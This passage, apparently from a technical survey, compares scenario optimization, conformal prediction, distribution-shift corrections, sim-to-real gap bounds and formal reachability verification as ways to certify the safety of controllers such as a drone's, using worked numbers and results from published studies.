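| | Recipe with α = 1% | ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above the threshold | 31 | 9 |
| Average risk | 0.98% | 0.31% |
| Probability that the risk exceeds 1% | 43% | just under 10⁻⁶ |

The right-hand column also describes the worst case for the ten-variable drone controller, which needed 3,260 flights with none discarded. In both cases the risk has a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 3,251.

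Conversely, a conformal argument gives the average risk in scenario theory. Suppose an engineer solves a fully supported program in d variables with N + 1 scenarios, one of them new, and scores each scenario by the value of its constraint at the solution. Removing any one of exactly d scenarios would change the solution, and these d have the highest scores. The new scenario is among them exactly when the design based on the other N fails in it. By exchangeability, this has probability d/(N + 1), the average risk that Calafiore and Campi obtained by leaving out one scenario at a time.

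Calafiore (2026) extends this argument to methods that discard r scenarios. If a design fails in a new scenario, that scenario, once added to the sample, must be either one of the r discarded scenarios or one of those that determine the solution. If at most ζ scenarios determine the solution, the average risk is at most (r + ζ)/(N + 1). The problem needn't be convex, but removing a scenario that is in neither group must leave the decision unchanged. Calafiore cautions that not every discarding rule satisfies this condition.

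### Certifying a threshold or a whole design

Conformal prediction calibrates one number for a predictor that is already fixed. Scenario theory also covers designs with many variables chosen using the same data. An engineer with 3,260 flights could tune the drone's nine gains and its drift limit together, or tune the gains on 1,885 flights and set only the drift limit on the other 1,375. Either way, at most 1% of new flights drift past the limit, except with probability at most β = 10⁻⁶. The first option uses all the flights for tuning, but only the second works for a neural network.

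Lützow, Garatti and colleagues combine scenario theory with conformal prediction in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026). They optimize the shape and size of a prediction set on all the calibration data, discard support constraints in batches, and apply the scenario bounds to the result. With one variable, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) had already used scenario theory to calibrate the variables that define a zonotope.

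Lützow and colleagues tested their method on predictions of a car's position at an intersection, using 2,000 calibration points, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. For predictions three seconds ahead, the average sizes of the ellipsoids over 500 runs were:

| Method | Average size |
|---|---|
| Shape and size from all 2,000 points | 5.64 |
| Shape from 1,000 points, threshold from 1,000 | 6.82 |
| Shape from 1,500 points, threshold from 500 | 7.55 |

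Splitting the data leaves fewer points for setting the threshold, so the risk varies more. To keep the risk below 5% with the same confidence, the engineer must aim for a lower average risk, which makes the sets larger. The advantage of not splitting nearly disappeared when a union of three ellipsoids replaced the single ellipsoid. An even split gave an average size of 2.79, compared with 2.76 for a heuristic that optimized everything together. The heuristic took roughly half a minute or more per run instead of a few milliseconds, and the paper's theorem doesn't cover it. The paper's methods also become too cautious when far fewer points than variables determine the solution.

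### Choosing the level after counting failures

A holdout test and a conformal threshold use the same binomial formula. In a holdout test, the engineer fixes the limit and the number of flights that exceed it is random, whereas in conformal prediction she fixes that number and the data determine the limit. Dietrich and colleagues found that Lin and Bansal's derivation mistakenly counted the failures first and then applied the conformal theorem.

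To repair the conformal argument, they apply a union bound over all K + 1 possible numbers of failures in K samples, which replaces β with β/(K + 1). In their test on reachable sets of the Duffing oscillator, with β = 10⁻⁹, the average bounds on the risk were:

| Samples K | Holdout test | Repaired conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The engineer can avoid this loss by keeping the set unchanged and reporting the holdout bound, or by choosing r before looking at the scores.

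Dietrich and colleagues also conclude that conformal prediction needs more data than scenario optimization for a high-confidence guarantee, but their experiment gave the two methods different targets. With 1,047 samples, they required the conformal set's coverage to be within five percentage points of 95%, which allows a risk of up to 10%, while the scenario program had to keep the risk below 5%. The conformal recipe puts 51 scores above the threshold, whereas the scenario program discarded six samples. At ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, the exact one-variable formula lets either method discard 15 samples.

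Their Proposition 1 gives a closed formula for the level at which both methods should keep the same number of samples. For 1,047 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives a level of 0.0023%, which corresponds to about −0.98 discarded samples. The formula fails because it uses the same number for the average risk and the high-confidence limit. At any realistic r, the risk exceeds its average for more than a third of calibration sets, so no such r can meet both requirements when β is small. The two methods are still equivalent, because choosing the same r in both always gives the same threshold.

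### Data efficiency on the Duffing oscillator

Paccagnan and colleagues, who include the developers of Pick-to-Learn, compared it with conformal prediction and a holdout test on the Duffing oscillator. Each method received N = 2,000 simulated endpoints and fitted a Christoffel-function set with polynomials of degree 10. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the endpoints for its initial set and ranked the rest by the Christoffel function's value. The certified risk averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions, with β = 0.01.

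They tried nine ways of splitting the data for each of the other methods, and kept the smallest set with a suitable risk bound. For conformal prediction, they matched the bound to Pick-to-Learn's as closely as possible without going below it. The median areas were:

| Method | Median area |
|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.36 |
| Holdout test | 0.41 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.41 |

Pick-to-Learn's sets were about 12% smaller than the conformal ones and had lower risk when measured on 500,000 new endpoints. The comparison favoured the conformal method by using the best of nine splits, and allowing for that choice would reduce its confidence from 99% to 91%. However, the result comes from one system with two state variables, and the developers chose the comparison. A degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients, so extra data improves the shape of the set. Pick-to-Learn's advantage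 would probably be smaller with a simpler shape or a much larger sample.

### Dividing the risk among modules

A drone may combine a camera network with a gust forecaster, and different teams may calibrate them on different flights. Calafiore's 2026 paper gives a rule for combining the modules' certificates. If module k has a risk of at most εₖ with confidence 1 − βₖ, then the probability that at least one module fails is at most the sum of the εₖ, with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the βₖ. This is a union bound, so it holds even if the modules' errors depend on each other.

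Two modules can together guarantee a total risk of 1% with β = 10⁻⁶ if each guarantees a risk of 0.5% with β = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each module's team would then need 2,895 flights if it discards none. If the teams can record both errors in the same flights, they can combine the errors into one score and need only 1,375 flights.

Calafiore also divides risk among the steps of a prediction. In his example, a simple linear model predicts a nonlinear system's output four steps ahead, and 120 calibration runs determine a separate error margin for each step. A controller then applies the largest constant input for which the predicted output stays below its limit by at least these margins. He compared three ways of dividing a total risk of 22%:

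| Where the rule allows most risk | Average input | Average probability of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| All steps equally | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| First step | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Allowing little risk at the last step requires a wide margin there, where the output comes closest to its limit, so the controller must use a smaller input. The certified risk of 22%, which holds with only 91–93% confidence, is also much higher than the measured risk, as on average about 6% of new runs left the tube formed by the four margins.

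Using a single score for the whole prediction avoids adding up the risks of individual steps. Huang and colleagues divide the error at each step by its standard deviation in the training data and use the largest result as the score. One threshold then sets the margin for every step, and later steps get wider margins if their errors usually vary more. For ε = β = 0.05, this requires at least 59 calibration trajectories, however long the prediction is. Dividing ε and β equally among four steps would require 349. An engineer who wants a particular pattern of margins can replace the standard deviations with other weights if she fixes them before calibration. Calafiore's rule is more useful when the modules have separate data or when each needs its own certificate.

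### Which method suits which task?

If the controller or reachable set is already fixed, the engineer needs only a holdout test to bound its risk. If she has a fixed predictor that still needs an error margin, conformal prediction suits the task because she can find the margin just by sorting the scores. The averaged guarantee may be enough if she recalibrates often or manages a large fleet, or if her data are exchangeable but not independent. It also needs less data: with α = 1%, 99 flights are enough. But with so few flights, there is a 37% chance that the calibration set she draws leaves the risk above 1%, so for a single safety-critical drone she should use the calibration-conditional version.

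Scenario optimization becomes more attractive when data are scarce and the same data must also determine the shape of the set or the controller's gains. The convex theorem is enough if the problem is convex and has few variables. A designer training a neural network would need Pick-to-Learn, unless she can simulate enough flights to set some aside for calibration.

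## What if the samples do not represent the conditions of use?

Nearly all the bounds so far assume that the sampled flights are independent draws from the distribution that future flights will follow. (Conformal prediction's averaged guarantee needs only exchangeability.) Control data often break this assumption, and an engineer can't tell from the bound whether they have, because the formulas give the same number either way.

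### Many measurements from a few flights

Counting every time step in a few long recordings as a scenario can be misleading, as *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* illustrates with real flight data. NASA flew a remotely piloted model aircraft into a stall 16 times under nominally identical conditions. Twelve of these flights provided 36,006 measurements of lift and of two angles that affect it. The researchers drew 1,350 of the measurements at random and fitted a band that predicts lift from the angles. With β = 10⁻⁴, at most 3.2% of measurements should fall outside the band.

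The band missed 1.36% of 5,000 other measurements from the same twelve flights and 1.92% of 5,000 measurements from the remaining four. Both figures are below 3.2%, but the theorem covers only the first. Random selection makes the 1,350 points nearly independent draws from the twelve recorded flights, not from all the flights the aircraft might make. For a claim about whole new flights, the sample size is 12. Even if a band fixed in advance had contained all twelve flights, the zero-failure formula would show only that the next flight has at most a 54% probability of leaving the band.

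In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) treat each day as one scenario when they schedule energy storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. They argue that departures on one day correlate very little with departures on the same weekday in later weeks. A year of records provides at most 365 scenarios, and a schedule fixed beforehand that worked on all 365 would have a risk bound of 3.7% at β = 10⁻⁶. The argument supports independence between days, but it doesn't establish that January and July follow the same distribution.

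### Weather and wear

Suppose storms occur in 5% of the sampled flights but in 30% of future ones. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses this kind of change for data that mix a calm regime with a crisis regime. If the controller's risk is V_calm in calm flights and V_storm in storms, raising the share of storms from π to p changes its overall risk by

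(p − π)(V_storm − V_calm).

If a controller never fails in calm weather but fails in 20% of storms, its risk is 1% when storms make up 5% of conditions, as in the samples, and 6% when they make up 30%, as in future use. The paper also proves a lower bound, which means that better analysis can't remove the penalty for a mismatch between the samples and future use.

If the engineer knows how the weather will change, she can correct for it with importance weighting. She weights each sampled flight by the future probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the sample, so each storm counts six times and each calm flight 0.74 times. This change in weather is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change. In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from concept shift, in which the same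 inputs lead to different outcomes. Motor wear causes a concept shift if the scenarios record only the initial state and the wind, because the same gust now pushes the drone further. Reweighting old flights doesn't correct their outcomes.

When conditions drift, the relevant distribution is also in the future. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) assumes that conditions follow a continuous path and that nobody has observed the distribution at the time of use. The most recent data are not always the most relevant, because the path may be a cycle. For example, flights from last winter may represent the coming winter better than flights from September.

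### Controllers and other agents that change the data

Whether a new controller changes the distribution depends on what the engineer counts as a scenario. The gusts don't depend on the controller, so in a simulator she can replay the same initial states and gust records with any controller. But if her samples are states or model errors from flights with an old controller, a new one will produce different samples, as with the camera images. Suppose the old controller never tilted the drone by more than 15 degrees and a faster one tilts it by 40. The recorded model errors then include none from tilts above 15 degrees. She can collect more flights with the faster controller, but retraining it on them changes the distribution again.

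Other agents may also react to the controller. Suppose engineers record human drivers and design a self-driving car that yields whenever someone edges into its lane. Their bound holds for drivers who behave like those they recorded. Once drivers learn that the car always yields, they may cut in more often, and the distribution of scenarios would then depend on the design.

### Adding the total variation distance

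The simplest repair adds the size of the change to the risk. Let P be the distribution of the sampled scenarios and P′ the distribution of future ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any one event:

TV(P, P′) = sup over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|.

The scenarios in which a controller x fails form one such event. Its future risk V′(x) therefore satisfies

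V′(x) ≤ V(x) + TV(P, P′).

If ε = 0.01 and the distance is 0.02, the future risk is at most 0.03. The confidence parameter β stays the same because it concerns only the draw of the original sample. P′ may depend on the controller, as with the drivers, provided that the distance never exceeds 0.02. The bound can't be tightened without further information, because the change might replace 2% of the flights, all of them safe, with failures.

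*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the inequality to study the classification of strategic agents, who adapt to the classifier. If a classifier is optimal for the assumed distribution, its risk under the real one is at most 2 TV(P, P′) above the lowest achievable. The factor of two arises because the inequality applies once to the chosen classifier and once to the best one.

A similar correction works if conditions drift during sampling. Suppose the flights are independent and flight i comes from its own distribution, at a distance tᵢ from the future one. Let t̄ be the average of these distances. If a fixed controller's future risk exceeds ε + t̄, its average risk over the N test flights exceeds ε. For a given average risk, the probability that all N flights succeed is highest when their risks are equal, so this probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. A holdout test with no failures therefore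 supports a future risk of at most ε + t̄. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a more general bound for conformal methods, but adds the distances instead of averaging them. For 1,375 flights at a distance of 0.02 each, the sum is 27.5, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Engineers rarely know the total variation distance, because it covers every possible event and they would need almost complete knowledge of both distributions to calculate it. Small changes also add up in long records. If one normally distributed number shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, the distance is 0.04. If 1,000 independent numbers all shift by that much, it is 0.89, even though the flights may go almost exactly as before. Xu and colleagues add that the distance does not reflect where two distributions differ, whereas the error in a conformal guarantee depends on how much they differ at the threshold.

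### Letting every scenario move a little

The Wasserstein distance between P and P′ is the smallest average distance we would have to move the scenarios of P to turn P into P′. The engineer first chooses how to measure the distance between two scenarios, for example by the largest difference in wind speed at any instant. She then assumes an upper limit μ on the Wasserstein distance, called the shift budget.

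To bound the future risk, she chooses a radius R and asks for more than success in the original scenario. Let V_R(x) be the probability of drawing a scenario in which some perturbation of size R or less makes x fail. Now pair each original scenario with its moved version so that the average distance is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the scenarios move further than R. If the design fails in a scenario that moved by R or less, V_R already counts the original. Hence

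V′(x) ≤ V_R(x) + μ/R.

The engineer can keep V_R small by requiring each sampled constraint to hold for all perturbations within R. An earlier theorem by Yan, Parise and Bitar applied only to designs that meet this requirement. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* also covers ordinary designs from convex programs with relaxation. Its bound on V_R is a slightly looser version of ε(s\*), in which s\* includes every sampled scenario that some perturbation within R turns into a failure. As R grows, this bound tends to rise while μ/R falls. The engineer can try h values of R and keep the best result if she multiplies β by h.

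The researchers tested the bound on random points from a disk of radius one. The design was the convex hull of N points, and it failed on any new point outside the hull. They then constructed two harmful shifts within the budget. One moved the outermost part of the distribution to the edge of the disk, and the other moved the part just inside the hull to just outside it.

| Points N | Budget μ | Best R | Bound on the risk | Risk after moving the outer ring | Risk after moving points across the hull's edge |
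|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 20.9% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0061 | 6.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

In both experiments the bound is about 1.8 times the larger of the two risks. The second shift was designed around the finished hull. The theorem allows this because it covers every distribution within the budget at once. It therefore also covers agents that react to a design, as long as their reactions stay within the budget.

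For the NASA data, the researchers fitted a second band to 15 perturbed versions of each measurement, taken from the surface of an ellipsoid that typically contains the differences between flights. The new band was 18% wider, but the bound on V_R fell from 12.0% to 2.9%, and the share of misses on the four new flights fell from 1.92% to 0.34%. This method doesn't use a Wasserstein budget, so the 2.9% bound applies to new flights only if the ellipsoid actually contains the differences.

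Pantazis and Chong applied the theorem to their reachable tubes. They fitted tubes to 1,000 trajectories, then increased the spread of the starting states and disturbances by about 5%, shifted their averages slightly, and tested the tubes on 3,000 new trajectories. They calculated that a budget of 0.0243 covers this change, and the bound held in all five repetitions. They caution that the extra term can become large for bigger changes unless R is adjusted.

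That extra term severely limits the method. To add no more than one percentage point, R must be at least 100 times the budget. If future winds differ from the sampled ones by 10 cm/s on average, the drone must tolerate any change of up to 10 m/s in nearly every gust record. The term disappears if the engineer knows that no scenario moves further than R. For example, if her wind sensor reads at most 10 cm/s too low, a tolerance of 10 cm/s is enough.

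The same trade-off appears in conformal prediction, where each flight has a single score. If the density of the scores is at most L, a margin of R adds at most LR to the risk, so the total increase is at most LR + μ/R. The best R gives 2√(Lμ), and Xu and colleagues use a slightly sharper bound, √(2Lμ). With a density of at most 5 per metre, this bound keeps the increase below one percentage point only if the Wasserstein distance is below 0.01 mm. They mainly use the bound in training, to make the scores less sensitive to shifts. On six datasets, this reduced the error in coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

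Total variation works better for rare but large changes. If storms make the wind 15 m/s stronger on 1% of flights, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance can be 0.15 m/s. Limiting the extra term to one percentage point would then require an R of 15 m/s.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can supply any number of independent flights, but its equations may be inaccurate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) first derives bounds for an exact simulator and then allows for a mismatch α. It assigns each run a cost and assumes that the probability of exceeding any given cost is at most α higher in reality than in simulation. For a pass/fail test, this adds α to the risk bound. The paper tests the correction on a simulated walking robot by changing the spread of its starting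 states. The bound held with its stated confidence whenever the resulting mismatch was at most α.

They also calculate how quickly confidence falls when an engineer ignores the mismatch. Suppose 1,375 simulated flights without a failure support the claim that the risk is at most 1%, with β = 10⁻⁶, but real flights fail half a percentage point more often than simulated ones. A controller with a real risk of 1% then has a simulated risk of 0.5% and passes the test with probability 0.1%, so the true β is a thousand times the stated one. If the mismatch is a full percentage point, such a controller might never fail in simulation, and the test can't rule it out.

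Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that α may be difficult to specify, and estimating it from real runs requires a lot of data. With 100 real runs and β = 10⁻³, a standard bound on the error of an empirical distribution leaves an uncertainty of 19 percentage points in α. Counting failures in the real runs uses the data more efficiently. If none of the 100 runs fails, the risk is bounded at 6.7% without any simulator.

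Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) instead use hardware data to correct the model in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. For each of many random state-command pairs, they run the hardware for one model step and compare the result with the model's prediction. The largest difference becomes the limit, as with the camera errors, so 1,375 pairs again give ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. They then add random disturbances up to this size to the model and test the controller in simulation. The method worked on a four-legged robot and on small wheeled robots without retuning on the hardware. The wheeled robots had to avoid others that moved at random, so the experiment didn't test how agents respond to the controller.

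The guarantee for the gap holds for single steps, with states and commands drawn from the same distribution as the sampled pairs. Akella and colleagues assume that the draws are independent and leave the choice of a suitable distribution largely to future work. As with other single-step guarantees, the bound for a whole run can be much weaker. The simulated disturbances are independent from step to step, whereas a model's errors may persist. If each error is at most 1 cm and goes uncorrected, 100 errors in the same direction can add up to 1 m. The sum of 100 independent errors, uniform between −1 and 1 cm, has a standard deviation of only 5.8 cm.

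Later work lets the gap vary with the state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, show why randomness matters. They tested a controller for a wheeled TurtleBot robot, designed with an earlier method that assumed a deterministic simulator. In 1,000 runs from one starting state in a simulator with noise, the robot collided 44 times.

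Their new method fits a function that bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. They estimate the average from repeated runs at a dense set of states and add margins for sampling error and for the states in between. The method assumes a known limit on the variance and known Lipschitz constants, which they suggest estimating from data. The sampling margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality, so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/β. With a margin of one standard deviation and β = 10⁻⁶, every combination of state and command needs a million runs. In their proof, they also apply the inequality to one combination at a time but claim the result for all of them together. A union bound would fix this for the sampled combinations by multiplying β by their number. The "real" system in their tests is itself a detailed simulator, so the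 tests don't measure the gap between that simulator and hardware.

Measuring the gap saves hardware tests only if the engineer reuses the measurement for other controllers, since for a single controller she could just count failures in the tests. But the other controllers may visit different states, where the gap may be larger.

### Which violations can data reveal?

Some violations of the i.i.d. assumption show up in the original sample. If bad flights tend to follow other bad flights, the flights aren't independent. If the late flights drift further than the early ones, conditions changed during sampling.

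After deployment, the engineer can compare new weather records with old ones without waiting for failures. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* proposes estimating such differences by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. With equal numbers of records, a classifier that is right 60% of the time on fresh records implies a total variation distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

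Weather records can't reveal worn motors, so the engineer must also monitor outcomes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares an upper bound on the original risk with a lower bound on the current risk, which it updates as new results arrive. This avoids alarms about shifts that leave the risk unchanged or reduce it. With 1,000 held-out points, the allowance for error in the original risk was about 2.5 percentage points, which makes smaller increases hard to detect.

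Detecting a higher failure rate also requires failures to happen first. If a drone's risk of failure rises from 1% to 3% per flight, 400 flights produce 12 failures on average. That would be strong evidence of an increase, because the probability of 12 or more failures at a 1% risk is below 0.001.

Past data can't show a change that hasn't happened yet. Recordings made before a self-driving car's release don't show how drivers will respond to it, and flights with a cautious controller don't show the model's errors at steeper tilts. In these cases, the engineer has to assume a limit on how much conditions will change, or release the controller gradually and collect new data at each stage.

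## How do sampled guarantees compare with formal reachability certificates?

A formal certificate proves that no trajectory of a mathematical model fails, as long as the starting states and disturbances stay within stated limits. The proof doesn't involve a probability distribution, so it still holds if conditions change within those limits. Dietrich and colleagues contrast this absolute coverage of all trajectories with the probabilistic guarantees of data-driven methods. But to produce a formal certificate, the engineer needs equations for the system and a way to compute with infinitely many states at once.

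### Pushing sets through the network and the dynamics

Set propagation encloses all the states a closed loop could be in, one control step at a time:

1. Describe the starting states as a simple set, such as a zonotope.
2. Pass this set through the network layer by layer to get a set that contains every possible command.
3. Solve the equations of motion for all these states and commands together, up to the next command, and enlarge the result to cover the numerical error.
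4. Check that the new set avoids the unsafe region, and use it as the starting set for the next step.

In the second step, the tool replaces each nonlinear unit with linear limits. A common type of unit outputs max(0, y). If y lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. The enclosure therefore contains every possible output, but also some that never occur.

These extra states can build up quickly. In the one-direction example, the controller corrects a tenth of the drone's offset at each image. If the offset is between −0.5 and 0.5 m, the correction is between −5 and 5 cm. A tool that did not track which correction belongs to which offset would calculate that the next offset could reach 0.55 m. After 200 images, its enclosure would extend about 95,000 km, although the real offset shrinks at every step. Practical tools therefore store the command as a function of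 the state. They also split the starting set into smaller pieces because the linear limits are tighter on each piece.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare such tools in a yearly friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools handled 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers, all on the same server. The table shows some of the results for three of the tools:

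| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
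| Airplane | 12 | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 2 s |

"Falsified" means that the tool found a trajectory that breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means that it found neither a proof nor a violation.

The quadrotor has to climb to a target altitude and stay there during a five-second run with 50 command updates. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach completed a proof only after shrinking the range of each of six starting variables a hundredfold, which leaves 10⁻¹² of the original volume.

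The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. No tool solved the docking problem, which has only four. CORA's enclosure grew rapidly over time, even though its simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety requirement. They also suggest that frequent control steps make enclosures looser, as in a cart-and-pole benchmark with 50 commands a second. CORA could verify that benchmark only after each range in the starting set was cut to 40% of its length. The hovering drone receives 100 commands a second for ten seconds and also faces gusts.

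Training can make a network easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller with standard training, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

All the networks in the competition had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

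### Working backwards from a collision

Set propagation follows a given controller forwards in time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the collision region and works backwards to find the states from which even the best controller can't guarantee safety. The version described earlier had no disturbances. Adding them turns the calculation into a game between a controller chosen to keep the drone out of the collision region and wind chosen to push it in.

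In discrete time, let l(z) again be the distance from state z to the collision region, and let W(z, k) be the smallest distance over the rest of the flight when both sides play their best from step k. At the final step K, W(z, K) = l(z). Before that,

W(z, k) = min{ l(z), max over u of min over w of W(f(z, u, w), k + 1) },

where u is the command, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. If W(z, k) ≤ 0, some sequence of disturbances can force a collision.

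*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) computed the continuous-time version for a two-aircraft game with three state variables, using a grid with 81 values per variable, or about 531,000 points. At the same resolution, the drone's 12 variables would require about 8 × 10²² points.

Neural networks can approximate W without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trained value functions for problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a safe set computed from an approximation of W is not a certificate. In a six-variable version of the aircraft game, DeepReach's value was too high at about half of all states, and it classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

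Givens and colleagues reduce such errors by penalizing a network mainly when it violates the equation in the direction that can make unsafe states look safe. Their network misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe. They also prove that if the violation is at most δ at every state and time, every unsafe state has a learned value of at most δT, where T is the time horizon. An engineer can therefore correct for the violation by treating all states with values up to δT as unsafe.

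Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points. With β = 0.001, this shows that the violation exceeds δ at no more than 1% of points. They acknowledge that this doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Many trajectories could pass through that 1%, as with barrier conditions checked at sampled states.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) close this gap in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* with a solver that either proves a limit on the violation throughout a region or returns a counterexample. They retrain the network on the counterexamples and check it again. They believe theirs is the first method to give sound guarantees for learned reachable sets in continuous time.

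### What each guarantee depends on

| | Sampled guarantee | Formal certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | At most a fraction ε of new flights fail, with confidence 1 − β | No trajectory of the model fails within the stated limits |
| What the engineer needs | Independent flights from the conditions of use | Equations of motion, the network's weights, and limits on starting states and disturbances |
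| What drives the cost | Mostly 1/ε, and also the design's complexity if the same flights shaped it | State dimension, network size, number of steps and size of the starting set |
| Why it may be too cautious | The sample is small | The enclosures contain states that never occur |
| What a failed attempt means | Some flight really failed, or the sample was too small | Either a real violation or an enclosure that was too loose |

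When formal tools work, they can be the better choice even on speed. CORA covered every starting state of the quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, whereas 1,375 simulations without a failure would show only that at most 1% of random starts fail. For the docking problem, the formal tools gave no answer, but the engineer could still simulate random runs and bound the failure rate.

JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the quadrotor, but two other tools verified the controller, so the result isn't evidence that the controller is unsafe. A failed simulation is more informative because it gives the engineer a particular flight to study. Formal tools also look for failed simulations. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it confirms the violation with set propagation to rule out numerical error.

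A correct certificate can still mislead. The quadrotor model leaves out wind and sets the starting tilt and rotation rates to exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a drone that starts with a tilt of one degree. Such omissions are easy to miss when the result is reported only as "verified".

Small modelling choices can also reverse the verification result. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools verified this version. The fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and it found a run that breaks the requirement. Each result is correct for its own model, so an engineer has to know which model describes her hardware.

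A sampled guarantee misleads in a different way, because the samples miss conditions that are rare, like the downdrafts in the earlier example, or absent from the simulator.

Extra margin protects a formal certificate against some modelling errors. Givens and colleagues prove that if the learned function satisfies the equation with a margin everywhere, it stays valid for any model error up to that margin. They tested this by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed steady until the relative speed error roughly matched the margin, and then rose.

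### Covering probability and covering space

Suppose one starting state in 2,000 leads the drone to a spot five metres from all its other endpoints. An estimated reachable set that leaves out this spot misses only 0.05% of the probability, well within ε = 0.01, but its spatial error is five metres.

The Hausdorff distance captures this second kind of error. It is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set, so it counts both reachable states that the estimate misses and unreachable places that it includes. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* shows how many endpoints an engineer needs to bring this distance down to r. The answer depends on several quantities:

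- n is the number of state variables.
- R measures the size of the starting set. It is the radius of a ball with the same volume.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, and T is the length of the flight. Two nearby starting states can move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- r₀ measures how thick the starting set is. Every point in it must lie in a ball of radius r₀ inside the set, which rules out thin spikes.
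- ρ limits how thinly the engineer samples any part of the starting set. The sampling density must be at least ρ times the uniform density everywhere.

The number of samples is of order (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ, often shortened to (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ for a starting set of fixed size.

To see why this many are enough to avoid missing anything, take a ball of radius r/2 around any reachable state. All starting states within e^(−LT)r/2 of the one that leads there end up in this ball. Because the starting set is thick, a random endpoint lands in the ball with probability at least

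q = ρ (r/(4e^(LT)R))ⁿ.

At most M = (8e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ such balls cover the whole reachable set. The probability that N endpoints miss at least one of them is at most M(1 − q)ᴺ, by a union bound. This is below β if

N ≥ (1/q)(ln M + ln(1/β)).

If every ball contains an endpoint, every reachable state is within r of an endpoint. The engineer must check separately that her estimate doesn't extend too far beyond the reachable set, as a convex hull might.

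The lower bound uses two starting sets that are hard to tell apart. Each is a large ball with a small round hole, and the holes are in different places. Each hole has radius h, slightly more than 2e^(−LT)r. The dynamics stretch everything by e^(LT), so each hole ends up with a radius of just over 2r. The centre of each stretched hole is reachable from the other starting set but is more than 2r from any point reachable from its own. No estimate can be within r of both reachable sets, so an accurate method has to distinguish the two starting sets.

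An endpoint helps only if it lands where the other system has its hole, which has probability (h/R)ⁿ. With probability (1 − (h/R)ⁿ)ᴺ, no endpoint does. The data then fit both systems equally well, so any method must fail at least half the time in one of them. Its probability of error is therefore at least half of this expression. It follows that every method has an error probability above β on some system if

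N < (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2β)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

Take R/r = 10, LT = 1 and β = 0.01. For n = 6, (10e)⁶ is about 4.03 × 10⁸. Dividing by 2⁷ and multiplying by ln 50 ≈ 3.91 gives about 1.2 × 10⁷ samples. For the drone's 12 variables, the same calculation gives about 8 × 10¹³.

The upper and lower bounds depend on r, R and e^(LT) in the same way, apart from a logarithm, but their constants differ. With uniform sampling and n = 6, the upper bound is about 6 × 10¹³ samples, five million times the lower bound, and the number of samples needed could be anywhere between the two.

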